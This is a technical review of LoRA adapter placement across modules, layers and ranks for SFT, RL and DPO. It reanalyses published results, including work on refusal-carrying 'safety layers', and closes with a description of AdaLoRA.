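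The argument is plausible but incomplete. If attention-only training just made the kernel five times smaller, a learning rate five times higher would compensate, and the learning-rate sweeps should have found it. So the attention part of the kernel must also have a different pattern, meaning that learning one token affects different tokens than it would in full fine-tuning. Counting parameters can't show this difference. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Adam rescales the step for each weight.

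The attention matrices also seem to contribute unequally. In the experiment by Ruscio and Thompson described earlier, adapters on the query and key matrices did worst at equal parameter counts. In Hu and colleagues' table, adapting the value matrix instead of the key matrix raised the WikiSQL score from 71.4 to 73.7. Attention-only adapters may do badly partly because about half of their parameters go to the query and key matrices. Comparing value-and-output adapters with MLP-only adapters of equal size would test this.

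AdaLoRA, which moves rank between matrices during training, also tends to favor the MLP, as a later section describes.

### Further comparisons

Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, ran a small pilot that is closer to alignment training than most of this work. They trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples of how an assistant should respond, as a first step towards their method for finding which individual matrices matter (see the next section). GPT-4o graded the model's answers to two sets of chat prompts, Vicuna and MT-Bench, and the multiple-choice test MMLU measured its knowledge.

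| Matrices trained | MMLU | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query, key, value | 42.65 | 5.13 | 3.35 |
| All four attention matrices | 42.03 | 5.21 | 3.31 |
| MLP | 43.06 | 5.40 | 3.41 |
| All attention and MLP matrices | 43.18 | 5.43 | 3.45 |

Adapting only attention does worse than adapting only the MLP on all three measures, but the gaps are small. Shi and colleagues call the drop notable, yet it is 0.10 points on MT-Bench. Leaving out the attention output matrix changed the MT-Bench score by 0.04, the same as the gap between adapting only the MLP and adapting all linear layers. The pilot therefore offers modest support for adapting the MLP over attention, and almost no evidence on whether adapting attention helps once the MLP has adapters.

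The Hugging Face reproduction guide recommends all-linear adapters and repeats the finding that a higher rank doesn't make up for leaving out the MLP. But its own experiment compares rank-1 all-linear adapters with full fine-tuning, so it doesn't independently test the choice of module types.

Adapters of equal rank can have different numbers of parameters, which makes module types harder to compare. *Is Attention Enough?* compares rank-8 attention-only and all-linear adapters on Qwen3-8B after SFT on mathematics, with three random seeds per setup. The study's worklog, *Attention-Only vs. All-Layer LoRA*, lists the same data, training schedule and answer extraction for both, but the all-linear adapters have about 2.8 times as many parameters. If they performed better, the extra capacity could be the reason. A tie would be easier to interpret, because the attention-only adapters would have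 done equally well with fewer parameters.

Two studies of quite different tasks also favor the MLP. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) examines adapters that store the contents of documents, so that a model can answer with little or none of the text in its context. Attention-only adapters scored 0.02 to 0.09 lower than MLP-only adapters on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's explanation is that these adapters mainly store facts, and models keep facts in the MLP.

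*Learning to Modulate pre-trained Models in RL* (2023) found that in control tasks, as in language, adapting the MLP tended to matter more than adapting attention. These tasks have no text to memorize, so storing facts is unlikely to be the only reason MLP adapters work better.

### What attention adapters add to MLP adapters

Attention-only adapters do worse than MLP-only adapters in every comparison above that reports results for both. Some studies find that all-linear adapters do better than MLP-only ones, and others do not.

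| Study | All-linear compared with MLP-only |
| --- | --- |
| Thinking Machines Lab | About equal in SFT and RL |
| Shi and colleagues | Higher by 0.12 on MMLU and 0.03 to 0.04 on chat scores |
| *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* | Worse in most settings |
| *Learning to Modulate pre-trained Models in RL* | Better, with more parameters |

The two older studies are harder to interpret. Thinking Machines Lab writes that Dettmers and colleagues found adapting all linear layers better than adapting only the MLP layers, while Biderman and colleagues found no benefit from adding attention. Yet HackerNoon's *How Module Type and Rank Impact LoRA's Effectiveness in Model Training*, which appears to reproduce an earlier version of the Biderman study, ranks adapting all linear layers first, only MLP layers second and only attention layers last.

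Differences in capacity may account for some of this. At equal rank on Llama-3.1-8B, all-linear adapters have about 1.5 times as many parameters as MLP-only adapters. The extra parameters should help when the data is more than the MLP-only adapters can hold, and make little difference otherwise. Comparing all-linear at rank 32 with MLP-only at rank 47, which has about the same number of parameters, could separate the effect of capacity from the effect of module choice.

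Capacity can't explain why the MLP-only adapter was better at storing documents, because an all-linear adapter could match it by leaving its attention part at zero. Unless the difference is noise, the attention adapters must have made training harder or the results on new questions worse.

All-linear is still the safer default. Any gain from the attention adapters is uncertain, but they make up only about a third of the parameters at equal rank, and adding them halfway through a run changes the setup. A user short of memory can drop them first. None of these comparisons used preference optimization, so the recommendation for DPO is based on results from SFT and RL.

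### Coverage and rank within one budget

With a fixed number of trainable parameters, a user can adapt a few matrices at high rank or many at a lower rank. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters at rank 256 have about as many parameters as all-linear adapters at rank 83. Hu and colleagues' results favor spreading the parameters across more of the attention matrices, and the Thinking Machines Lab results favor spreading them to the MLP as well.

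In the text reproduced by HackerNoon, adapting more modules improved results more than raising the rank from 16 to 256 did. It also adds far fewer parameters. In Llama-2-7B, adapting all linear layers instead of only the attention layers, at the same rank, multiplies the number of adapter parameters by about 2.4, while raising the rank from 16 to 256 multiplies it by 16.

However, adapting more matrices can have a drawback. *GAIN* (2026) measured how much GPT-2 Large forgot when it was adapted to new domains, using the rise in perplexity (how badly a model predicts text). The paper tested adapters on the attention output matrix alone and on all four attention matrices.

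| Rank | Output matrix only | All four attention matrices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | +11.7% | +21.6% |
| 16 | +13.3% | +27.4% |

Adding three more types of matrix increased forgetting much more than doubling the rank did. A lower learning rate reduced the rise for all four matrices to 15.8%, still above the figures for the output matrix alone. These results come from one small, old model and leave out the MLP. They don't show that all-linear adapters cause more forgetting than attention-only adapters that have learned the new task equally well.

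Biderman and colleagues found that higher ranks also led to more forgetting, though on code even rank-256 models forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones. After SFT on code, a rank-64 model averaged 0.509 on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.414 for the fully fine-tuned model. A developer who wants to preserve existing abilities should test them directly rather than assume that a small adapter will preserve them.

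### When rank limits supervised fine-tuning

Adapting every matrix doesn't help much if the adapters are too small for the data. In Thinking Machines Lab's SFT runs, low-rank adapters that ran out of capacity kept improving, but each further example helped less.

Biderman and colleagues measured how much rank matters when adapters are applied to all linear modules of Llama-2-7B. After four passes over about 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, the model solved 35.8% of HumanEval problems at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7%. On mathematics, rank 64 came close to full fine-tuning.

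The table compares the best rank-256 result with the best full fine-tuning result in each setting. Continued pretraining means training on plain text from the new domain, without questions and answers.

| Training | Benchmark | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on code | HumanEval | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| SFT on mathematics | GSM8K | 0.634 | 0.642 |
| Continued pretraining on code | HumanEval | 0.224 | 0.263 |
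| Continued pretraining on mathematics | GSM8K | 0.203 | 0.293 |

Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens, or about 20 billion bits at roughly one bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter, at which the adapter could store about 1.3 billion bits. That is far less than the data contains, so the adapter's shortfall is unsurprising.

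The result for SFT on code fits the estimate less well. A rank-64 adapter has about 160 million parameters, enough to hold about 320 million bits, yet it did much worse than full fine-tuning on a dataset of 73 million tokens. Step size might explain some of the gap. Biderman and colleagues set α to twice the rank, so α/r stays at 2 and the first updates grow with the rank. They searched for the best learning rate for LoRA as a whole. If all three ranks shared that rate, the higher ranks took larger steps.

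This also helps explain why Dettmers and colleagues found that rank made no difference. Alpaca is a small set of short instructions, so small adapters may have been enough. Similarly, when Biderman and colleagues trained on a broad mix of chat and instruction data, even their lower ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality. Teaching a model to behave as an assistant seems to need a lower rank than teaching it to program.

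### Tiny ranks in reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines Lab reports that rank-1 adapters on all matrices matched full fine-tuning in RL on mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B. On a larger and harder set of problems, Qwen3-8B models trained with adapters of different ranks learned at almost the same speed as one trained with full fine-tuning. Hugging Face found that a rank-1 adapter on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept up with full fine-tuning in average training reward over 500 steps.

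Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, reach the opposite conclusion. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with all-linear adapters of rank 1, 8, 16 and 32 and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. They report that rank 1 severely limits reasoning and recommend a moderate rank.

However, their published averages don't match the individual scores in the same tables, so the last column below is the plain mean of the six scores.

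| Model | Published average | Mean of the six scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before RL | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| Rank 8 | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| Rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| Rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |

The published average is about 6 points higher than the mean for every trained model, but only about 4 points higher for the model before RL. The published averages are therefore still useful for comparing ranks, but not for comparing the trained models with the starting model. Going by the means, rank 32 brought no improvement, and rank 1 made the model about 2 points worse.

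If an adapter's only problem is that it is too small, the model should score about the same as it did before training. A drop suggests that something else went wrong in training, or that the scores are noisy. Noise is plausible because three of the six test sets have only 30 problems each. Rank 16 also scored higher than rank 32, even though a rank-32 adapter can represent any change that a rank-16 adapter can.

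The paper also understates the size of the rank-1 adapter. Adapter size is proportional to rank, so if rank 32 trains 1.55% of the parameters, as the paper reports, rank 1 trains about 0.048%. The paper gives 0.0015%, the result of dividing by 32 twice. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.048% is about 700,000 parameters, which could store about 1.4 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The run had 1,024 steps and a batch size of 128, so it supplied about 131,000 right-or-wrong rewards, or about a million if the batch size counts problems with eight attempts each. Each reward carries at most one bit, so the adapter could have stored all of them in either case.

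The learning rate is another possible cause. Yin and colleagues used only 1e-5 in their main comparison and tried only lower rates elsewhere, while Thinking Machines Lab searched for the best rate in each setup. The best rate can also depend on rank. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found that lower ranks had lower best rates in SFT on Qwen3-4B. But the Hugging Face run used 1e-5 for its rank-1 adapter, so that rate can work, at least on another model.

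So rank 1 can be enough for RL on problems with checkable answers, but the result depends on the model and on careful tuning. The capacity argument shows that a small adapter has room for what the model can learn from the rewards, but training may still not find a good solution at that rank. There is little reason to use rank 1 without a separate search for the learning rate, since even rank 16 on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B adds less than 1% to the model's parameters.

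## Choosing which layers to adapt

Adapters usually go on every layer. A user who leaves some layers out can give the others a higher rank without adding trainable parameters. Whether this helps depends on whether some layers matter more than others, which researchers have tested in two ways. Some change or freeze parts of a trained model to find the layers a behaviour depends on. Others train only some of the layers and compare the results.

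The two tests, resetting a layer after training and training it alone, can give different answers for the same model. Suppose a model outputs (1 + a + b)x, where a belongs to an early layer and b to a late one. Both start at 0, and the target is 2x. Gradient descent on both raises each to 0.5. Setting b back to 0 then undoes half of the change in output, so the late layer appears half responsible. But training b alone would have raised it to 1 and reached the target. An intervention on a trained model shows which layers produce a behaviour after one training run, but other layers might also have been able to learn it.

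The literature on "shallow" safety alignment is about output tokens, not early layers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, depth means the number of output tokens, counted from the start of the response, that safety training affects.

### Layers that carry refusals

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers that carry refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7b-chat, gemma-2b-it and Phi-3-mini. They put 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests into the same template and recorded the vector at the last position after each layer. The template always ends with the same token, so these vectors start out identical and can only differ later because attention brings in information from the request. In the first layers, the vectors for an ordinary and a harmful request were about as similar as those for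 two ordinary requests. In the middle layers they became less similar than those for two ordinary requests, and this gap widened quickly before levelling off. Three of the models have public pretrained versions, and none of these showed a noticeable gap, so it probably came from post-training.

A gap between activations doesn't show which weights produce it. Li, Yao and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a constant close to 1 and counted how many of 721 harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refused. They adjusted the upper edge of the range, then the lower edge, to find where scaling had the largest effect. This gave layers 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat and layers 11 to 15 of 32 in Phi-3-mini. In their examples for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they scaled layers 7 to 12.

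In Llama-2-7b-chat, the lower edge of the range is much clearer than the upper edge. Scaling layers 6 to 14 raised refusals from 169 to 297, but including layer 5 reduced them to 189. When scaling started at layer 9, the model refused 227 questions if it ended at layer 13, 237 at layer 14 and 218 at layer 15. Those differences of 10 to 19 questions out of 721 are weak evidence for ending the range at layer 14.

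The location also depends on how safety layers are defined. Wei Zhao and colleagues identified them by removing layers and measuring how much safety declined (*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-Specific Editing*, 2024). According to Li, Yao and colleagues, the two methods identified entirely different layers in Llama-2-chat.

The freezing experiments are more relevant to adapters. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Li, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on ordinary conversations, once with all layers trainable and once with the safety layers frozen. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model did not refuse.

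| Model | Before fine-tuning | All layers trained | Safety layers frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1.4% | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| gemma-2b-it | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% |

Freezing other contiguous layers didn't preserve the refusals, so the benefit didn't come simply from training fewer weights. Freezing the middle layers also had almost no effect on performance on the new task. The overlap between the models' answers and the reference answers averaged 0.274 with or without freezing. The models could therefore learn from this kind of data without changes to their middle layers. When the training data included harmful examples, freezing those layers gave only partial protection.

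Behaviours other than refusal may depend on different layers. When Li, Yao and colleagues copied the second half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's layers into the pretrained model, it answered questions more coherently but still didn't refuse harmful ones. Copying in the safety layers and all the layers before them didn't improve its answers. The late layers therefore seem to hold much of what makes this model a competent assistant.

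Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between base and SFT models, with much smaller effects. Replacing the first or last fifth of OLMo2-13B's layers lowered its MMLU score by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They found a similar pattern on other benchmarks and models. The MMLU differences are too small to mean much by themselves, because a score of about 0.65 has a standard error of 0.004 even on all of the test's roughly 14,000 questions. MMLU mainly tests knowledge from pretraining, so swapping layers in either direction may change the score very little.

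### ILA, a ranking of individual matrices

Shi and colleagues combine the two kinds of test. Their method, ILA, first finds which parts of a trained weight delta matter, then trains the model again with the less important parts frozen. Its "layers" are single matrices. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B each have 225 of them, seven in each of the 32 layers plus the output head. The procedure has five steps:

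1. Train the model with LoRA, or with full fine-tuning, until the loss is nearly stable.
2. Freeze both the original weights and the weight deltas.
3. Give each matrix i a score s_i, and multiply its delta by σ(s_i), which lies between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust only the scores, by gradient descent on the training loss.
5. Rank the matrices by score. Shi and colleagues count the top 75% as important.

During the fourth step, each matrix has the weights

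W_i = W_i(before) + σ(s_i) ΔW_i

A score near 1 after the sigmoid keeps the delta, and a score near 0 removes it. Shi and colleagues define the ideal mask as one that keeps a limited number of matrices, but the loss they actually minimize has no penalty for keeping more. All the scores could rise together. The ranking therefore depends on how strongly the loss pushes each one, which is

∂L/∂s_i = σ(s_i) (1 − σ(s_i)) ⟨G_i, ΔW_i⟩

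Here G_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to matrix i, and the angle brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries. All the scores start at the same value, so the first step of plain gradient descent ranks the matrices by how much the loss would fall if each one's delta grew slightly. This ranking comes closer to measuring usefulness than the norm of the delta does, because it accounts for direction. But doubling a delta doubles its product, so matrices that changed more still have an advantage.

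The scores also don't account for redundancy. If either of two matrices could have learned the same thing, full training might split the change between them, and both would get high scores. A low score could mean that a matrix has nothing useful to learn, or that it learned little because other matrices had already learned the same thing.

### What 90% overlap means

Shi and colleagues ranked the matrices of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B by importance on three instruction datasets: LIMA (1,000 examples), No Robots (10,000) and Alpaca-GPT4 (52,000). For each pair of datasets, the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of important matrices was between 0.89 and 0.93.

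Two sets that each contain three quarters of the matrices must overlap a great deal. For random sets, the formula used earlier for changed weights gives approximately

J = 0.75² / (0.75 + 0.75 − 0.75²) = 0.60

Even two sets chosen to be as different as possible would have an overlap of 0.50, so the observed 0.90 is less remarkable than it sounds, though it is still far above chance. Each dataset excludes about 56 of the 225 matrices. Two datasets would share about 14 of these exclusions by chance, but an overlap of 0.90 means they share about 47.

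Changing the dataset made no more difference than changing the random seed, which gave overlaps of 0.91 to 0.92 on LIMA. Starting all scores at 4 instead of 1 made more difference, giving an overlap of 0.78, because exactly where the list is cut depends on the optimization as well as the model. Rankings from LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same dataset overlapped by 0.80 to 0.86.

The ranking doesn't carry over well to other models. Overlaps between Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B ranged from 0.66 to 0.75. At 0.70, the two models would share about 26 of their 56 excluded matrices, which is more than chance but less than half. Within one model, the ranking settles fairly early. Its overlap with the final ranking was 0.69 after 1% of training and 0.91 after 25%.

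### Training the high-ranked matrices

Shi and colleagues found that freezing the low-ranked matrices helped, which is consistent with those matrices contributing nothing useful. The table gives MT-Bench scores, out of 10, after training on the No Robots dataset.

| Model | LoRA, all matrices | LoRA, about 25% frozen | Full, all matrices | Full, about 25% frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.02 | 4.33 | 4.18 | 4.37 |
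| Mistral-7B | 4.68 | 4.87 | 4.55 | 4.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.58 | 4.69 | 5.11 | 5.23 |

None of these gains is convincing alone. In another table of the same paper, the Llama-2-7B model with frozen matrices scores 4.15 instead of 4.33, although its other three scores are identical. That difference of 0.18 is as large as most of the gains. But MT-Bench scores improved by 0.10 to 0.31 in all 18 combinations of the three models, three datasets and two training methods, so a small real benefit is more likely than chance.

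Freezing randomly chosen matrices instead didn't give the same benefit. On Llama-2-7B, two random selections scored 3.96 and 3.89, compared with 3.98 for training everything, so the ranking must contain some useful information.

Shi and colleagues also trained only the highest-ranked matrices of Mistral-7B, with these results:

| Matrices trained | MMLU | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
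| All | 61.95 | 6.25 | 4.68 |
| Top 30% | 61.89 | 6.27 | 4.75 |
| Top 20% | 61.83 | 6.12 | 4.53 |
| Top 10% | 62.09 | 5.99 | 4.39 |

Adapting only the top 30% of the matrices worked as well as adapting all of them. With the top 10%, the MT-Bench score fell by 0.29, which is more than most of the gains Shi and colleagues report from freezing, though they describe the drop as slight. MMLU scores hardly changed in any setup, which is unsurprising because training on chat examples isn't meant to teach the facts MMLU tests.

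The experiments did not include a control that trained a random 30% of the matrices. The closest substitute was a run that used Llama-2-7B's ranking to choose which of Mistral's matrices to train. It scored 4.60 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.75 using Mistral's own ranking and 4.68 when training everything. Llama-2-7B's ranking was largely wrong in its details for Mistral but still produced a similar score, which suggests that many different selections of this size may work for this kind of training.

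Training only 30% of the matrices reduced memory use by 59% for full fine-tuning but by 13% for LoRA, which also ran 11% faster per step. Finding the ranking requires a partial training run first, so users who already train with LoRA gain little unless they reuse the ranking for several runs.

A smaller experiment on reasoning is less informative. Freezing 25% of the matrices in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 77% to 79%. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, which is one more correct answer.

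### Preference training in the first and last layers

ILA can select matrices anywhere in the model. Other studies train contiguous blocks, which are easier to compare with a map of weight changes by depth.

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this for DPO. They gave Llama-3.1-8B supervised training on chat data, then trained only its first or last layers on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, and the AlpacaEval 2 score is adjusted for length. The MT-Bench scores in the first and last rows are averages of the published scores for the two conversation turns.

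| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.06% | 3.6% | 6.71 |
| Last layer | 4.03% | 8.2% | 5.67 |
| Last three | 4.05% | 10.4% | 6.32 |
| First layer | 14.94% | 24.8% | 7.37 |
| First three | 16.38% | 25.3% | 7.40 |
| All 32 | 20.16% | 26.2% | 7.47 |

Training the first layer alone achieved 94% of the full improvement on Arena-Hard and 69% on AlpacaEval 2, while training the last three layers achieved 30% and 6%.

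Training the last layers lowered the MT-Bench score below that of the model without DPO, which suggests that something went wrong in those runs. The learning rate is a plausible cause. All four partial runs used 5e-6, whereas the full run used the best of several settings. On Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning scored only 12.05% on AlpacaEval 2 at 5e-6, compared with 25.20% at 5e-7. If late layers also need a lower rate, the table understates how much they can learn. Searching for each block's best learning rate would settle this.

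The experiment also leaves out the 26 layers in between, so it shows only that early layers did far better than the last layers under these settings, not that they are the best place for preference training.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues used the result to design an adapter that is a whole extra layer instead of a low-rank update. They copied the first layer, set the copy's output and down projections to zero so that it initially changed nothing, and placed it before the original layers. Training only this added layer gave Qwen2.5-7B an Arena-Hard score of 45.1%, compared with 45.5% for full fine-tuning and 42.5% for LoRA at rank 128. The added layer had 222 million parameters, and the LoRA adapters had 308 million. Adding a second and third layer to Llama-3.1-8B didn't help. This is more evidence that changes at the input end can be enough, but again the researchers didn't test a layer added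 in the middle for comparison.

### Supervised training in blocks

For supervised training, the clearest comparison by depth comes from *DiaBlo* (2025), which proposes training only square blocks along the diagonal of each weight matrix. Restricting this method to eight consecutive layers of Llama3-8B gave the following accuracy on GSM8K:

| Layers trained | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0–7 | 60.67% |
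| 8–15 | 58.92% |
| 16–23 | 40.47% |
| 24–31 | 31.63% |

Either of the first two blocks could be better, because the 1.75-point difference between them is about one standard error on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. The 18-point drop from the second block to the third is much too large to be noise. A difference in the number of trainable parameters can't explain it, since the blocks have the same matrices with the same shapes.

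Zhao and colleagues instead recommend adapting the middle layers. They divided the OLMo 2 models into five blocks of layers, trained LoRA adapters on one or more blocks, and compared the results with adapters on all layers. On the 7B model, training only the second block (20% to 40% of the depth) raised GSM8K accuracy from 0.28 to 0.375. The abstract reports a largest gain of 10.2%, slightly more than this 9.5-point difference. The best selection for the 13B model was the middle three blocks, which raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.30. For the 32B model, it was the second and third blocks, which raised accuracy from 0.29 to 0.32.

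Training only the first or last fifth of the layers did worse than training all of them. Training the first fifth scored 0.22 on the 13B model and 0.25 on the 32B model. On the 1B model, training the last fifth scored 0.135, compared with 0.19 for all layers.

There are two reasons to treat the gains cautiously. The best block differs from model to model, and reporting the best of several selections makes the gain look larger than it would be for a block chosen in advance. The 7B model also unexpectedly outscored the 13B and 32B models, possibly because something about the training or the answer format held the larger models back. If so, a method could score higher by disturbing the model less, without being better at teaching mathematics.

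The parameter counts are also unclear. Zhao and colleagues write that they kept the total nearly constant, but also that the selected blocks used fewer parameters. They used ranks of 8 and 64. Adapting a fifth of the layers at rank 64 takes 1.6 times as many parameters as adapting all layers at rank 8, but only a fifth as many if the ranks are equal. A selected block could therefore have had more capacity than the adapters it outperformed, or much less.

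Zhao and colleagues examined depth in finer detail by dividing OLMo2-13B into ten blocks and measuring accuracy on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements.

| Depth of the trained block | Accuracy | Depth of the trained block | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10% | 0.450 | 50–60% | 0.475 |
| 10–20% | 0.459 | 60–70% | 0.450 |
| 20–30% | 0.469 | 70–80% | 0.422 |
| 30–40% | 0.476 | 80–90% | 0.397 |
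| 40–50% | 0.477 | 90–100% | 0.382 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the useful region runs from 20% to 80% of the depth, but their figures support a range that ends at about 60%. The block from 60% to 70% scored no higher than the first block, and the one from 70% to 80% scored lower. All of these scores are low, and if the task was a choice between toxic and harmless, all are below the 50% expected from guessing. The scores form a smooth curve, so they are probably not pure noise, but they may reflect how each block shifts the answer the model tends to give rather than how well the model detects toxicity.

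### Early or middle

The studies disagree about how well adapting the first layers works. It worked best in the DPO experiment, about as well as adapting the next block in *DiaBlo*, and poorly in the GSM8K results of Zhao and colleagues. The disagreement comes partly from what each study compared. Zhu, Xie and colleagues tested only the first and last layers, so adapting a middle block might have worked better than either.

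The training objective may also matter. Preference training on chat responses has to change which of several plausible answers the model gives, and changing the input representations may be enough to do that. Learning to solve mathematics problems may require changes to intermediate calculations. But this can't explain why adapting the first layers worked well in *DiaBlo* and badly for Zhao and colleagues, because both measured GSM8K after supervised training. The two studies used different base models and different kinds of adapters, and their learning rates may have suited some blocks better than others. Training early, middle and late blocks of one model with both SFT and DPO, and tuning the learning rate each time, could separate these explanations.

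The studies agree more about the last layers. Adapting them gave the worst results in *DiaBlo* and in the ToxiGen test, and far worse results than adapting the first layers in the DPO experiment. Shi and colleagues found something similar by freezing blocks. Freezing the first matrices of Llama-2-7B lowered its MT-Bench score from 3.98 to 3.71, while freezing the last ones gave a score of 3.99.

One reason is that a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, which can build on it and carry it to other tokens through attention. A change in the last layer can make particular words more or less likely, but no layers follow to build on it, so it affects the rest of the response only through the words the model has already written.

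Zhao and colleagues' measurements of individual layers fit this division. They tried to predict the next token directly from each layer's output. In OLMo2-32B, accuracy stayed below 0.05 for the first 50 of 64 layers, then rose above 0.60 on MMLU text. The last layers appear to turn a largely complete result into a choice of token. Adapting only those layers can change how the model expresses that result but has much less influence on how the model reaches it.

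These results are the strongest evidence so far against placing adapters where the weights moved most. In OLMo2-13B, the attention weights changed by about 0.05 in early layers and over 0.10 in the last, but the last tenth of the model was the worst block to train on its own. Harada and colleagues found the strongest correlation between weight changes and accuracy gains at about 60% of the depth, near the upper end of the range where training a single block worked well.

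A layer's sensitivity to damage is also a doubtful guide to whether it is worth training. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) cites work in which deleting or swapping early and final layers harmed models much more than deleting or swapping middle layers. It proposes training selected critical layers and reports that this is effective. But a layer can be indispensable to the model even if training it on new data helps little. The final layers seem to be an example, since removing them does great harm while training them alone brings little benefit.

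Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes stored weights in similar proportions across the layers, and none of these block comparisons used it, so a user training this way has little basis for leaving out any layers. For SFT and DPO, adapters on all layers are a reasonable default, and a user who has to save parameters should remove the adapters on the last layers first. Putting the whole parameter budget into the early or middle layers is worth testing, but the reported gains are too inconsistent to rely on.

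### Forgetting

Zhao and colleagues also argue that middle layers are safer to train because new information there adds to the model's existing knowledge, whereas in the last layers it overwrites that knowledge. To test this, they measured the perplexity of OLMo2-13B on two sets of instruction prompts after training different blocks.

| Layers trained | IFEval | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40–80% of the depth | 14.54 | 13.60 |
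| Last fifth | 14.65 | 13.72 |
| All | 14.70 | 13.76 |

They report that the middle block stayed closest to the untrained model. But the values differ by only about 1%, and perplexity on instruction prompts doesn't directly measure whether a model has kept its knowledge of history or its ability to program. The middle block in this test also differs from the one that gave the 13B model its best GSM8K score, so it is unclear how much the model had learned.

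The freezing test by Shi and colleagues checks knowledge more directly, and it doesn't support the overwriting theory. Llama-2-7B scored 44.58 on MMLU with everything trained, 44.61 with the last matrices frozen and 44.02 with the first matrices frozen. If training the last layers destroyed the model's knowledge, freezing them should have raised the score by more than 0.03 points.

Training at the input end can also cause forgetting. After preference training in the added first layer, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.2% to 72.7%, although its MMLU score fell by only about one point. Llama-3.1-8B improved on GSM8K, from 57.0% to 60.7%. Zhu, Xie and colleagues didn't repeat these tests with an added layer at another depth, so their results don't show whether the layer's position caused Qwen's drop.

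The best evidence that forgetting depends on depth concerns refusals. Li, Yao and colleagues compared models that had learned the new task about equally well and found that freezing the safety layers preserved most of their refusals. The middle block that worked best for OLMo2-7B would be roughly layers 6 to 12 in a 32-layer model, almost entirely inside the band that carries refusals in Llama-2-7b-chat. Training adapters there might improve mathematics efficiently but also weaken refusals. A developer who adapts only the middle of a safety-trained model should test its refusals before and after training, and compare the results with those from adapters that leave out the refusal layers.

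## Adjusting rank during training with AdaLoRA and DyLoRA

A user who chooses modules and layers in advance has to rely on evidence from other models and other data. *AdaLoRA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) leaves part of that choice to the training run. Every matrix starts with an adapter of the same rank, and the total rank starts somewhat above the user's target. During training, the algorithm removes the least useful directions across all the matrices until the total reaches the target. DyLoRA has a different aim, which is to train a single adapter that the user can later cut down to any of several ranks.

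### Triplets and the orthogonality penalty

AdaLoRA replaces LoRA's product BA with three factors:

W' = W + PΛQ

P has r columns, Q has r rows, and Λ is a diagonal matrix with entries λ₁ to λ_r. The weight delta is therefore a sum of r pieces, each made of one column of P, one λ and the corresponding row of Q. Zhang, Chen and colleagues call each piece a triplet. P and Q start at random values and Λ starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first.

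The form imitates a singular value decomposition, with the λs as singular values. Computing an actual decomposition of every delta again and again would be too slow, so AdaLoRA adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes the columns of P and the rows of Q towards perpendicular unit vectors:

R(P, Q) = ‖PᵀP − I‖² + ‖QQᵀ − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix. In a run on SST-2, a sentiment classification test, both terms fell to around 0.001 early in training.

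The penalty also addresses the objection that ranking LoRA's components is arbitrary because an invertible matrix G can mix them without changing the model. If P and Q consist of perpendicular unit vectors and the λs all differ in size, only the order and signs of the triplets remain arbitrary. Each score then describes a specific triplet, although triplets with nearly equal λs can still mix.

### The importance score

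The score starts from the sensitivity of each trainable number w in the adapter:

I(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|

The sensitivity of a weight w is a first-order estimate of how much the loss L would change if w became zero. A w of 0.02 with a gradient of 0.5 has a sensitivity of 0.01.

A single batch gives a noisy estimate, so AdaLoRA keeps two running averages and multiplies them:

Ī(t) = β₁ Ī(t−1) + (1 − β₁) I(t)

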